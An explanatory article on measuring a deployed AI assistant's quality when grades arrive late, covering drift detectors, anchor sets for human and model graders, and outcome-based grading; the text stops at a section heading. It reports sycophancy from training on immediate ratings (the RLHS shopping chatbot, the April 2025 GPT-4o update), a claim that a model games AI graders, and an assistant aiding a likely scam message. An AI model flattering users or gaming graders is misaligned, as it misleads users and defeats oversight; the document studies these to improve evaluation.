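Accuracy fell with every increase in delay, but not proportionally. On photo locations and landmarks, the first ten steps of delay caused more than half of the total loss. On the portraits, most of the loss came at longer delays, partly because men's hairstyles changed around 1970 and models with late labels took longer to recover. With a delay of 100 steps, the portrait model also had no labels for more than a third of the stream, which lowered its accuracy for a reason unrelated to changes in the portraits.

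The time a step covers depends on the dataset. The 39 million location photos date from 2007 to 2014, so 100 steps of 128 photos cover roughly one day, whereas 100 steps of yearbook portraits cover about 34 years. A delay of two or three hours lowers accuracy on photo locations by a quarter, even though places don't change that fast. A likely reason, cited by Csaba and colleagues, is that pictures of the same category arrive in bursts. A model with immediate labels can do well by repeating recent answers, and even a short delay prevents this. Part of the measured loss is therefore specific to such streams.

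More computing power did not close the accuracy gap between training with and without delay. On photo locations without delay, extra training at each step raised accuracy from about 15% to more than 25%. With a delay of 100 steps, accuracy ended between 9.3% and 9.6% at every computing budget. On landmarks, extra training still helped with delay, but the gap widened from 1.1 percentage points at the smallest budget (4.5% without delay, 3.4% with it) to 9.4 points at 12 times that budget (22.2% and 12.8%).

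Csaba and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which additional training on late labels fits the model more closely to outdated data. A further test on landmarks supports this explanation. At a delay of ten steps, a model trained on the newest labelled images plus a random selection of older ones reached 14.8%. Replacing the newest images with more random old ones raised this to 18.4%, and replacing them with stored images that resembled the current unlabelled ones raised it to 23.3%. The most recent labels were less useful than older labels for images similar to the current ones.

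That method depends on having suitable old examples. In the main comparison, it recovered all of the loss on landmarks at ten steps of delay, but only a third on photo locations and almost none on the portraits. It addresses the traffic term of the error formula, because familiar kinds of images had become more or less common. Old labels help less when the stream contains something new.

Prati and de Faria cite a broader result by Parreira and Prati (2026), who tested 11 datasets with seven lengths of delay and found that measured performance falls as delay grows. This fall does not by itself show that late scores are wrong, because a model that learns from late labels really does get worse.

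### Drift detectors

A drift detector raises an alarm when the statistics of a data stream change, which could warn an operator that an old score no longer applies. ADWIN, a widely used detector, keeps a window of recent results and drops the older part when its average differs from that of the newer part. If the results are errors, the detector needs labels, so late labels delay the alarm.

Ceschin, Gomes and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning (In) Security*, tested this on Android malware. They ran a continually updated classifier with and without ADWIN and delayed the labels by different numbers of days. With immediate labels, ADWIN improved detection considerably. With labels one day late, the classifier did better overall without ADWIN, and with ADWIN its precision (the share of its malware verdicts that were right) fell to half its original value. They say that what the model is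 learning is already out of date when ADWIN reports a change, so it misses more malware.

A one-day delay is short for malware detection. Ceschin and colleagues cite a study in which antivirus products took about 19 days to detect most new threats. Attackers deliberately change their methods, so the malware result is probably near the severe end of what an ordinary support assistant would face.

Scarce labels make the problem worse. In *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments*, ADWIN either missed the change or found it after the model had recovered. On the simulated stream for which the paper reports detection scores, ADWIN performed well only when more than a quarter of the cases had labels and the typical delay was under 200 steps. Sampled review usually labels a much smaller share of cases.

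A detector that monitors only the inputs avoids the problem, and one such detector found the changes promptly in the same experiments. But the researchers had created most of those changes by corrupting the input data, which is the kind of change it can find. It would detect a surge in group bookings at the airline, but not a new release that gives worse answers to the same questions or an extension of the refund period that makes old answers wrong.

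Even with immediate labels, a detector can signal that a model has got worse when only the traffic has changed. Prati and de Faria tested this by changing only the proportions of two classes. With a standard detector that tracks the overall error rate, the share of runs with a false alarm rose by up to 70 percentage points. Detectors that tracked each class separately showed no such increase. But on two real datasets in their original order, these same detectors raised false alarms in 68% to 99% of runs, after being tuned to 5% on shuffled data. The real streams kept changing in ways unrelated to the change under test.

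This is a reason for the airline to use separate alarms for ordinary and group questions, and to tune them on its own past data in date order. The airline doesn't need a detector for its own releases, because the log already has their dates.

### From classifiers to language models

None of these experiments tested a language model. However, the error formula, the lag under a steady trend and the bias from missing grades are calculated the same way for a paragraph about refunds as for a fraud verdict, because the arithmetic requires only that each output count as a pass or a failure.

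The sizes of the effects do not carry over, even from one set of classifier streams to another. *When Does Oversampling Help?* compared 15 classifiers on six artificial and six real streams with late labels, and its conclusions from the artificial streams about which methods were worth using did not hold on the real ones.

The model and grader terms also behave differently for language models. The classifiers kept learning as labels arrived, so late labels made the models themselves worse. A deployed language model usually stays fixed between releases, so its model term tends to be zero for weeks and then jump, as in the example of the sudden rise. The grader term was largely absent from the image experiments because a photo's location is a settled fact, but grader drift can affect the grades of written answers.

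An operator can get a more relevant estimate from its own records. The airline can take past weeks whose grades have all arrived, score them all with one grader version, and work out what a report with a three-week delay would have shown at the time. Suppose the failure rates for weeks 1 to 8 were 5.0%, 5.4%, 5.2%, 6.1%, 6.0%, 6.8%, 9.5% and 9.1%, with a new release at the start of week 7.

| Week | True failure rate | Rate from three weeks earlier | Error in points |
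|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.1% | 5.0% | −1.1 |
| 5 | 6.0% | 5.4% | −0.6 |
| 6 | 6.8% | 5.2% | −1.6 |
| 7 | 9.5% | 6.1% | −3.4 |
| 8 | 9.1% | 6.0% | −3.1 |

The late report would have been about two points low on average and 3.4 points low at worst. These figures include the model and traffic terms and sampling error, but not the grader term, because the grading standard did not change. They also cover only one release, and the next could be worse. If the airline's limit is a failure rate of 10%, a late score of 4% would stay under it even with the largest error in the table added. With the same error, a score of 7% would go over, so the airline should get fresh grades before it gives the assistant more to do.

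## Checking whether the graders have changed

The airline's reconstruction of past weeks left out the grader term of the error. To measure it, the airline needs grades of the same outputs from two dates. If the grades differ, the graders have changed.

### Why people's standards move

A reviewer who has read 200 refund answers may start to fail answers for small faults that she let pass in her first week, or she may stop noticing those faults. Tiredness can make grades at the end of a shift less consistent than those from the morning. New instructions, such as the airline's rule of 20 March about the claim form, change every reviewer's standard on the same day.

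Staff turnover can change the team's failure rate even if no reviewer changes her standards. If a reviewer who fails 10% of answers leaves, and someone who would fail 20% of the same answers takes over her third of the queue, the team's failure rate rises by about three percentage points. Reviewers also lose context as outputs age. By 23 March, the web page that the assistant looked up on 2 March may be gone, and reviewers then can't tell whether an error came from the assistant or the page.

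The grading log helps to tell these causes apart. A new instruction causes a sudden, lasting change in grades on a known date, while tiredness produces a pattern that repeats every shift. The effect of turnover disappears when the airline plots each reviewer's grades separately.

Reviewers also revise their criteria because of what they read. Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, called this "criteria drift". Their tool, EvalGen, helps people write criteria for grading a language model's outputs and turn those criteria into automatic checks. Users needed criteria before they could grade, but grading helped them work out their criteria, and some criteria depended on the particular outputs they had seen. A reviewer at the airline might think of a rule about tone only after reading a refund answer that is correct but rude, so her earlier grades would follow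 a different standard from her later ones.

The new criteria may well be better, so keeping the old ones is not always best. The airline can have its reviewers grade a varied pilot batch, settle the instructions, and then grade the batch again. It should log each later revision under its own edition number.

Even experts working at the same time can apply very different standards. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by a model. Before any discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched a colleague's only 53% of the time, barely above chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. When they reported strong confidence after the discussion, their preferences matched those of researchers outside the discussion 68% of the time.

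Baig and colleagues used a model to sort 129 of the disagreements by cause. In 17% one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know of relevant earlier work. Different expectations about what would work accounted for 23%, and different weights on importance, feasibility and novelty for another 21%. Discussion can clear up a misreading, but people who weigh novelty differently may still disagree afterward. So if one reviewer grades an output in February and another in April, a difference between their grades is weak evidence of drift. Having the same person grade it twice, or using many outputs and reviewers, gives better evidence.

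### Building an anchor set

An anchor set is a fixed set of outputs with agreed grades, which graders rescore at intervals. Examining boards use the same method when they mix essays with agreed marks into the pile a marker has yet to score. They can also have this year's markers rescore some of last year's essays to compare marking between the two years.

*TASTE* gives a way to reach agreed grades when experts differ. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident in both scores after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. For proposals that answered the same question, requiring the two-point gap raised agreement with other researchers from 68% to 83%, but it cut the number of pairs from 58 to 18. The finished set of 92 pairs also includes proposals that answered different questions, and other researchers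 agree with its labels an estimated 77% of the time.

Clear cases make dependable anchors, but a small change in strictness affects the grades of borderline outputs first. The airline should include both kinds and report their results separately. For borderline outputs, whether reviewers still give the agreed grade matters more than whether that grade is right.

Reviewers shouldn't know which outputs are anchors, because people grade more carefully when they know they are being checked. Anchors should look like any other item in the queue, with their original dates hidden, and should be spread across shifts and reviewers. People remember unusual outputs, so the airline should replace perhaps a fifth of the set each quarter and keep the rest so that it can compare scores between the old and new sets. It should also store the web pages and tool results as they stood when the assistant answered,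 along with the date graders should use when checking facts, because reference answers go out of date.

### An apparent fall in quality

Suppose reviewers passed 90% of 400 outputs in February and 82% of 400 in April. The managers conclude that the assistant has become worse. But the queue in both months also contained the same 100 anchors, 80 with an agreed grade of "pass" and 20 with an agreed grade of "fail".

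| Agreed grade | Passed in February | Failed in February | Passed in April | Failed in April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass (80 anchors) | 77 | 3 | 69 | 11 |
| Fail (20 anchors) | 3 | 17 | 2 | 18 |
| All 100 | 80 | 20 | 71 | 29 |

The reviewers passed nine fewer anchors in April, although the anchors hadn't changed. Adjusting for this nine-point fall turns the eight-point fall in live outputs into a one-point rise, so stricter grading can account for the whole decline.

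The comparison of averages should come with a measure of agreement, because opposite errors can cancel. If reviewers wrongly fail ten anchors and wrongly pass ten others, the pass rate stays the same. Plain agreement with the agreed grades was 94% in February and 87% in April, but some agreement would occur by luck. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

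Chance agreement is how often the reviewers would match the agreed grades if they kept their overall pass rate but assigned grades at random. In April they passed 71% of anchors and the agreed grades pass 80%, so chance agreement is 0.71 × 0.80 + 0.29 × 0.20, or about 0.63. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. April's kappa is (0.87 − 0.63) / (1 − 0.63), or 0.65, down from 0.81 in February.

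Kappa depends on the mix of passes and failures among the anchors. If 95% of the anchors deserve to pass, a reviewer who passes everything matches 95% of the agreed grades but has a kappa of zero. An anchor set therefore needs a fair number of failures, usually a larger share than live traffic has.

That difference in mix makes simple subtraction inexact, because strictness affects good answers and bad answers differently. A better correction uses the two error rates separately. Let a be the share of good answers that reviewers fail, b the share of bad answers that they pass, and p the pass rate they report. Then

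true pass rate = (p − b) / (1 − a − b)

In February, a was 3/80 and b was 3/20, which corrects the reported 90% to 92.3%. In April, a was 11/80 and b was 2/20, which corrects the reported 82% to 94.4%. The assistant seems to have improved by about two points.

However, the estimate is sensitive to small changes in the anchor results. If the reviewers had failed 8 good anchors in April instead of 11, the corrected April figure would be 90%, below February's. The airline no longer has evidence that the assistant got worse, but 100 anchors are too few to prove that it didn't.

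A direct check is to grade old and new outputs in the same session. The airline draws 200 of the February outputs at random, mixes them with 200 from April, hides the dates and gives them to today's reviewers. Suppose they pass 81% of the February outputs and 82% of the April ones. With both months graded to the same standard, the eight-point fall disappears. This comparison doesn't require the anchors to resemble live traffic, but it has a margin of error of about eight points either way. It also requires 200 extra grades each time, whereas the anchors, once made, serve many purposes.

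The airline should set its threshold for action before it sees the results. If a five-point shift would change a decision, the anchor set has to be large enough to detect one. When about 15% of anchors change grade between sessions, as here, a margin of error of five points either way requires about 230 anchors. With a smaller set, chance alone will often produce a shift large enough to trigger action.

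The right response depends on how the grades have changed. If one reviewer has drifted, the airline should retrain her and recheck her recent grades. If the whole team has moved in one direction, the airline can correct the scores with the formula while it retrains everyone. If grades have changed in both directions, correction can recover the average but not the individual grades, so an output that triggers a refund or a shutdown needs a new grade. If grades have changed because of a deliberate change in instructions, the reviewers don't need retraining, but the airline should regrade a sample of old outputs under the new rule before it compares scores from different months.

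### Reruns for model judges

A model judge doesn't tire, but its standard can change after an unannounced update, or after a colleague rewords its prompt to deal with one complaint. The airline should pin the judge's exact version, prompt, settings and reading order where possible. It should still rerun the judge on the anchor set every night, since a pinned version name doesn't guarantee an unchanged model. A judge that starts afresh for each output retains no record of the anchors, so the airline doesn't need to hide them in the queue.

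Grades will vary a little even if nothing has changed. When Baig and colleagues repeated the same comparisons in the same order, the probability that a judge gave to a proposal changed by three to five percentage points on average for four recent Claude models, and by eight or nine for three GPT models. An operator should run the judge on the anchors several times in one day to find its normal variation. If six of 200 grades usually change from one run to the next and 20 change overnight, the operator should log a new grader version from that date. The operator should also check the spread of scores. On an anchor set, this check would have immediately exposed the replacement Mistral judge that gave 93% of proposals the same score, even if its average had looked normal.

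Changing a judge's prompt or settings can affect its grades as much as switching to a new model. *TASTE* works as an anchor set for judges because its pairs and labels are fixed and anyone with access can run another judge on them. The table shows how often Anthropic's model Fable 5 chose the proposal that the experts preferred, before and after the researchers changed how they ran it.

| Change | Pairs | Before | After |
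|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the experts' scoring guide to the prompt | All 92 | 46% | 60% |
| Raising reasoning effort from low to maximum | All 92 | 48% | 60% |
| Hiding the question, when both proposals answered the same one | 18 | 31% | 47% |
| Hiding the questions, when the proposals answered different ones | 74 | 69% | 61% |

One overall score is not enough, because in the last two rows the same edit helped with one kind of pair and hurt with the other. Baig and colleagues attribute the poor result on same-question pairs to judges giving too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions in the scoring guide not to. Swapping the order of two proposals also changed some judges' probabilities by as much as 25 points, so the researchers averaged the two orders to limit this effect.

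Changing the prompt can even reverse which judge scores higher. On a subset of 52 pairs, Fable 5 scored 62% and Anthropic's later model Opus 5 scored 56% when prompted to predict a particular researcher's rating. When prompted to give their own judgment, Fable 5 scored 57% and Opus 5 scored 62%. An operator who changes the judge's model and prompt in the same week can't tell which change moved the scores, so operators should make one change at a time and rerun the anchors after each.

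### What a lower score on the anchors can show

Of the 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested on all 92 pairs, Fable 5 agreed with experts most often, at 60%, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts. With chance agreement at 50%, these figures give a kappa of 0.20 for Fable 5 and 0.54 for the experts. Opus 5, the newest of the 19, scored 51%. If a laboratory had upgraded its judge from Fable 5 to Opus 5, agreement with experts would have fallen by nine points, to about chance.

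The fall is less alarming once it has a margin of error. The standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, of a 60% score on 92 independent pairs is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 92) = 0.051

or about five percentage points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 50% to 70%, which fits the margin of roughly ten points either way that Baig and colleagues give for each model. If the two judges' errors are unrelated, the standard error of the difference between them is about seven points, and a nine-point fall is well within what chance could produce. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size, the test would need nearly 500 pairs.

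The true uncertainty is probably larger because the pairs overlap. They come from only 50 proposals, four of which appear in ten pairs each, so a judge that misreads one of those four may get several pairs wrong.

The results look much like chance. The 19 scores range from 41% to 60%, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points, about what sampling error alone would give if every judge were equally good. If the preferences of 19 unrelated judges bore no relation to the experts', the best judge would be expected to score about 60%. Five successive versions of Anthropic's Opus scored 54%, 45%, 49%, 55% and 51%, with no sign of steady improvement or decline. Fable 5's score also rose with reasoning effort, from 46% to 58%, when it rated one proposal at a time, which is some evidence of real skill. But that test used the same labels, so it is not independent confirmation.

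Because both judges graded the same items, an operator who owns the anchor set can compare their grades item by item, which is more informative than comparing two percentages. A nine-point fall on 92 pairs means the new judge got about eight fewer pairs right. If the judges disagreed on only eight pairs and the old judge was right on all of them, the new judge is very probably worse, because equally good judges would produce a split this lopsided less than 1% of the time. If they disagreed on 40 pairs, with the old judge right on 24 and the new one on 16, the evidence is much weaker, because equally good judges would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time. The operator should therefore keep every individual grade, not just the monthly average.

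Even a real fall would show only that the new judge agrees less with these labels, not that the new model is worse at research. On 16 of the 92 pairs, most of the outside researchers' sampled scores favoured the proposal that the label rejects, so some disagreement with the labels may be reasonable. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) tested a different skill by having models design a series of experiments on a fixed problem while a separate coding agent carried them out. On eight tasks, the best model, Opus 5.5, reached the same score as the best human attempts with less than half as much computing for its experiments. Sherburn scored the models by what their experiments achieved, whereas *TASTE* scores them by whether they share experts' preferences about proposals that nobody has carried out.

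### Why a pinned judge can still fail

Pinning keeps the standard the same, so last month's scores and this month's remain comparable if the outputs are of the same kind. It doesn't prevent judge drift, the loss of accuracy when the outputs change. In *TASTE*, four-fifths of the pairs came from different questions, and Fable 5 agreed with the experts on about 62% of all pairs when it saw the questions. If half the pairs had come from different questions and half from the same question, its agreement would have been 50%.

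New models also produce kinds of output that the judge was not tuned on. The airline may have tuned its judge on short answers, and a later assistant may write long ones with a mistake in the sixth paragraph. A model may also become good at satisfying automated graders. The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, had the impression that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wants. If this one writer's unmeasured impression is right, a pinned judge could give higher scores even though users see no improvement. Reward models can fail in the same way when the model being trained changes.

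Rerunning the old anchors can't reveal this problem, because they contain none of the new outputs. Each month and after every release, people should grade a random sample of recent outputs without seeing the judge's scores. Suppose the judge agrees with people on 90 of 100 anchors, as it always has, but on only 75 of 100 outputs from the new assistant. The judge grades the new assistant's work poorly, even though it hasn't drifted. Before concluding this, the airline should check that its reviewers still grade their own anchors as before, since a change in how they grade would also lower their agreement with the judge.

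The airline should then add some of the newly graded outputs to the anchor set and keep the old ones. The old anchors show whether the standard has moved, and the new ones show whether the judge can apply it to current work. When the airline replaces the judge, it should run both judges on the same live outputs for a few weeks and have the new one regrade a sample from earlier months. It has to do this before the provider retires the old version, because after that the old judge can't score new outputs.

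## Deciding whether to wait for the outcome

The checks on graders depend on a reviewer being able to tell a good answer from a bad one by reading it, which nobody can yet do for some outputs. Suppose a traveller asks an airline's assistant whether 50 minutes is long enough to change planes, and the assistant says yes. A reviewer who reads the exchange that afternoon can check whether the answer is clear and fits the airport's published minimum, but can't know until the day of travel whether the traveller caught the second flight. The airline can grade the answer now on how good it looks, or later on what happened.

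### Why immediate ratings reward pleasing answers

People who rate advice as soon as they get it have to predict the outcome, and the advice shapes their prediction. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that training on such ratings therefore rewards a model for making users too hopeful. If a shopping assistant falsely claims that a television has 8K resolution, the buyer expects to like it and gives the assistant a high score.

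Their argument compares two ways of valuing a conversation. Let s be the true state of the world (here, what the television can do), z the user's state of mind after the conversation, and U(s, z) the benefit the user can expect from acting on it. Then

foresight value = average of U(s, z) over the states s that the user now believes in

hindsight value = average of U(s, z) over the states s that a separate model of the world predicts

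Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to the buyer and an unsuitable one −1. If the assistant has made the buyer 90% sure that an unsuitable set is suitable, the foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. If the world model represents the set's features correctly, the hindsight value is −1. The assistant can raise the foresight value by being more persuasive, but this can't raise the hindsight value as long as the world model never sees the conversation. The assistant can still learn something false from a mistaken world model, but it gains nothing by misleading the user about it.

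Liang and colleagues put this into practice by giving a chatbot a table of three products, each with a price and eight features, that a simulated user couldn't see. The user had a requirement, questioned the chatbot, and bought one product or none. The world model then simulated the result, such as whether the purchase met the requirement. A rater compared two such episodes with their results in view and chose the better one, and these choices were used to train the chatbot in the usual way. No human rated anything during training. A single language model, Llama 3.1 70B, served as both the rater and the world model, and produced 10,000 training comparisons for each task.

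The true benefit was scored as 0 if the user bought nothing, −1 if the purchase failed the requirement, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Under immediate feedback, simulated users grew more satisfied during training, but their benefit fell below zero, so they would have done better to buy nothing. With simulated hindsight, both satisfaction and benefit rose.

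Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people recruited online, with half using each chatbot. Participants chose whether to buy a product and gave a rating. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, everyone gave a second rating, and buyers decided whether to keep the product or return it.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
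|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An operator who saw only the first row would have concluded that the chatbots were equally good. The early ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback also had no significant correlation with the true benefit, so the operator could not have used them to reliably predict which purchases would turn out badly.

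The experiment's conditions favoured grading by outcome. Participants were not spending their own money, and the result was a yes or no that the chatbot could usually read from its table, so a bad purchase was rarely due to chance. Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may not capture situations with many stages. Where simulation works, it gives the rater an outcome within seconds, so the operator gets some of the benefit of a late grade without the wait.

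### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made a similar mistake with ChatGPT, which by the company's count had 500 million weekly users. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

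The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

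Users' approval misled OpenAI again when it decided to release the update. The new version did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but no pre-release test measured flattery, and OpenAI went ahead based on the users' response.

The expert testers noticed a problem without knowing any outcomes, so better early grading might have been enough to stop the release. Measuring satisfaction later does not by itself make it a safe guide, since a user who enjoys flattery in the first week may still enjoy it in the tenth. The second rating in the shopping experiment was more accurate because buyers had learned a new fact in between.

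### Reading users' later reactions

The first evidence of a bad answer is often the user's next message. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a ChatGPT user who asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, and the assistant wrote code that deleted entire rows, with no backup. The fault became clear only when the user ran the macro and complained that all the data was gone.

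Sheahan's method, which OpenAI published in January 2026, looks for such reactions in stored conversations from users who allow this use of their data. A model searches for conversations in which the user's mood worsens and assesses whether ChatGPT caused this. Models then group the faults into common types. Conversations with worsening mood were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

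Violations can be twice as likely in conversations with bad outcomes and still be rare there. Suppose the user's mood worsens in 5% of conversations, and 2% of those contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. Searching only that 5% would miss more than 90% of all violations, and 98% of the conversations searched would contain none. This kind of search is therefore better for finding kinds of failure that nobody thought to test for than for estimating how common failures are.

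Searching by user mood also depends on unhappy users staying long enough to react. Someone who loses a spreadsheet and closes the window leaves no reaction to read. The search can also miss harmful requests, because a user who gets help with one may be delighted. In one of Sheahan's examples, the assistant polished a message asking another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The search found the conversation only because the message expressed distress, which Sheahan calls a fortunate catch. OpenAI used mood to choose which conversations to inspect and did not train the model to improve users' mood. Training on mood would risk rewarding flattery again.

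### Answer keys that go out of date

Facts can also change during the wait, as when the airline's longer refund period made a correct old answer look wrong. Factual benchmarks with outdated answer keys make the reverse error and mark correct current answers wrong. The shares of outdated answers that Jiang and colleagues found apply only to time-sensitive questions, so the effect on a total score depends on how many of these a test contains. If a tenth of the questions are time-sensitive and half of their stored answers are outdated, a model that knows all the current facts loses five percentage points. An older model that still gives the outdated answers loses none of these points and may outscore a better successor.

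An operator can prevent both errors by storing each reference answer with the dates when it was true. The airline's key would give 14 days for answers up to 17 March and 30 days from the 18th, and a reviewer would grade each output by the entry for the day the assistant produced it. If the operator overwrote the old entries instead, reviewers would grade new answers correctly but misgrade old ones.

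### How knowing the outcome biases the grader

A late grader usually knows how things turned out, which makes the outcome seem more predictable than it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. The classic experiments are in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Fischhoff gave students a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, with four possible outcomes. One group estimated the probability of each outcome from the account alone. Four other groups did the same, but their account ended with a sentence presenting one of the outcomes as fact. For three of these groups, that sentence was false.

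In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher average probability when they believed it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. In one group, the probability given to a British victory rose from 34% to 57%. Students also changed their minds about which facts in the account had mattered.

Telling people to ignore the outcome barely helped. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing what happened, and the rise was still 9.2 points. The rise was 8.7 points when he asked others to guess the answers of students who hadn't known the outcome. An instruction to "judge the answer by what the assistant knew at the time" is therefore unlikely to prevent hindsight from affecting a grade.

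Attempts to repeat these results have had mixed success. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists three. A 2021 study of 890 people repeated the second experiment and found a clear effect, with an average difference of 0.60 standard deviations. The entry lists the other two, from 2024 and 2025, as failures.

Outcome bias is a different error: people judge a decision by its result even when they know what the odds were. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when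 the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician had known the same facts both times. Across seven such pairs, decisions that ended well scored 0.70 higher.

That design probably understated the bias, because each student saw both versions and many remembered and repeated their earlier rating. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, showed each of 692 people only one version of the heart case. Either the patient or the physician chose the operation, and the difference was 0.77 standard deviations for one of these decision-makers and 1.1 for the other. Among people who said that outcomes should not count, it was still 0.64. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, in *Looking back on the London Olympics*, report that hindsight and outcome bias independently affect how people evaluate decisions, so removing one may leave the other in place.

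All of these experiments concerned decisions by people, so the effect may be larger or smaller for grades of AI outputs. But a reviewer who grades the output after hearing that the traveller missed the connection is making the same kind of judgement as Baron and Hershey's students.

Using the outcome is sometimes reasonable. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result is fair evidence against a decision when the decision-maker may have known things that the judge doesn't. If a reviewer can't see what the assistant looked up, a missed flight is a reason to suspect that it ignored a warning. Once the reviewer can see every lookup in the log, the outcome is much weaker evidence of how well the assistant used what it found.

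A single outcome is also a poor way to grade an answer when luck plays a large part, but many outcomes together can help compare two versions of a system. Suppose travellers who follow one assistant's advice miss 5% of their connections, and those who follow another's miss 15%. If we take one traveller from each group, both catch their flights about 81% of the time, so both answers get the same grade. With 300 travellers in each group, we would expect 15 and 45 missed flights, and the difference is obvious.

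### What the 90-day wait costs

An operator that decides to use outcomes has to choose how long to wait for them. In *Class Imbalance Evolution and Verification Latency in Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction*, for example, Cabral, Minku and colleagues wait 90 days. They label a change to a program defective as soon as someone traces a defect to it, and clean if nobody has done so by the end of that period. If a defect appears later, they correct the label and train their defect-prediction model on that change again.

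The figure comes from ten open-source projects. The median time for a defect to surface was 15 to 43 days in four projects, 97 to 117 days in another four, and 201 and 416.5 days in the last two. So in six of the ten, more than half of the defective changes would still have counted as clean on day 90.

The project Neutron shows how slowly the labels improve. A quarter of its known defects surfaced within 30 days, half within 103 and three-quarters within 272. About 24% of its changes were defective, which for 1,000 changes gives these figures:

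| Wait | Defective changes found | Changes labelled clean | Of these, actually defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60 | 940 | 180 (19%) |
| 103 days | 120 | 880 | 120 (14%) |
| 272 days | 180 | 820 | 60 (7%) |

The true error rates are higher, because the data omits defects that nobody had found when the study ended. A longer wait would reduce the errors but leave the data older. Cabral and colleagues chose 90 days partly because earlier research had recommended training on changes from the past 90 days, as older changes could make predictions worse. They tried only 90 and 180 days in their own experiments.

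Later studies found that the best wait depends on the purpose. Song and Minku, in *A Procedure to Continuously Evaluate Predictive Performance of Just-In-Time Software Defect Prediction*, looked at teams that track a model's accuracy as labels arrive. Across 13 projects, the choice of wait usually changed the estimated accuracy only a little, though sometimes a lot, and it rarely changed which model scored best. Shorter waits usually gave better estimates of current accuracy. Song, Minku and Yao (2023), in *On the validity of retrospective predictive performance evaluation procedures*, examined one-off evaluations of past records. A wait of only 15 days worked well there, and the error in estimated performance was always below 3%. The wait sets only the minimum age of a change in such an evaluation, and most changes are much older, so their defects have had longer to surface.

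By the same reasoning, the airline could compare two versions of its assistant after a short wait, as long as their failures come to light equally fast. They wouldn't if one version were better at sounding right, as the shopping chatbot trained on immediate feedback was. To decide whether a particular answer was correct, the airline needs to wait longer, and it should use its own records to set the wait for each kind of question. A bad answer about a connection shows up on the day of travel, but one about refunds may not show up until the airline rejects a claim weeks later.

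### Grading twice

The airline can grade an output early, based on what the assistant could have known, and again later, based on what happened.

A reviewer should give the first grade within a few days, before anyone knows the outcome. She sees the question, the assistant's lookups and the policy in force that day. She marks the answer sound or unsound and writes down how likely she thinks a bad outcome is. She has to record the estimate at the time because people misremember their own predictions. Fischhoff describes a study in which people predicted the results of Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. He and a colleague asked them weeks or months later what they had predicted. For events they believed had happened, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had given.

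The airline sets the date for the second grade in advance, long enough after the answer for most failures of that kind to surface. A different person records what happened. If nobody has complained, the entry should read "no problem found by day 90" rather than "correct", since a fault may still appear. When the airline can't follow up every output, it should follow up a random sample, not just the complaints. Both grades stay in the log with their dates.

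| First grade | Outcome | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Good | The assistant did its job | None |
| Sound | Bad | Bad luck, or a fault the reviewer couldn't see | Compare the number of such cases with the reviewers' estimates |
| Unsound | Good | Good luck | Count it as a failure and fix the cause |
| Unsound | Bad | The assistant's mistake | Fix the cause and help the traveller |

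In the second row, reviewers need many cases to tell bad luck from a hidden fault. Suppose they passed 400 answers about connections and put the average chance of a missed flight at 5%. They should expect about 20 missed flights, and chance alone would rarely produce more than 29. If 22 travellers miss their flights, the airline has no reason to change the first grades. If 40 do, the reviewers are approving bad advice, and the airline should find out what those 40 answers have in common and add it to the grading instructions.

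## Updating an old score with a small fresh sample

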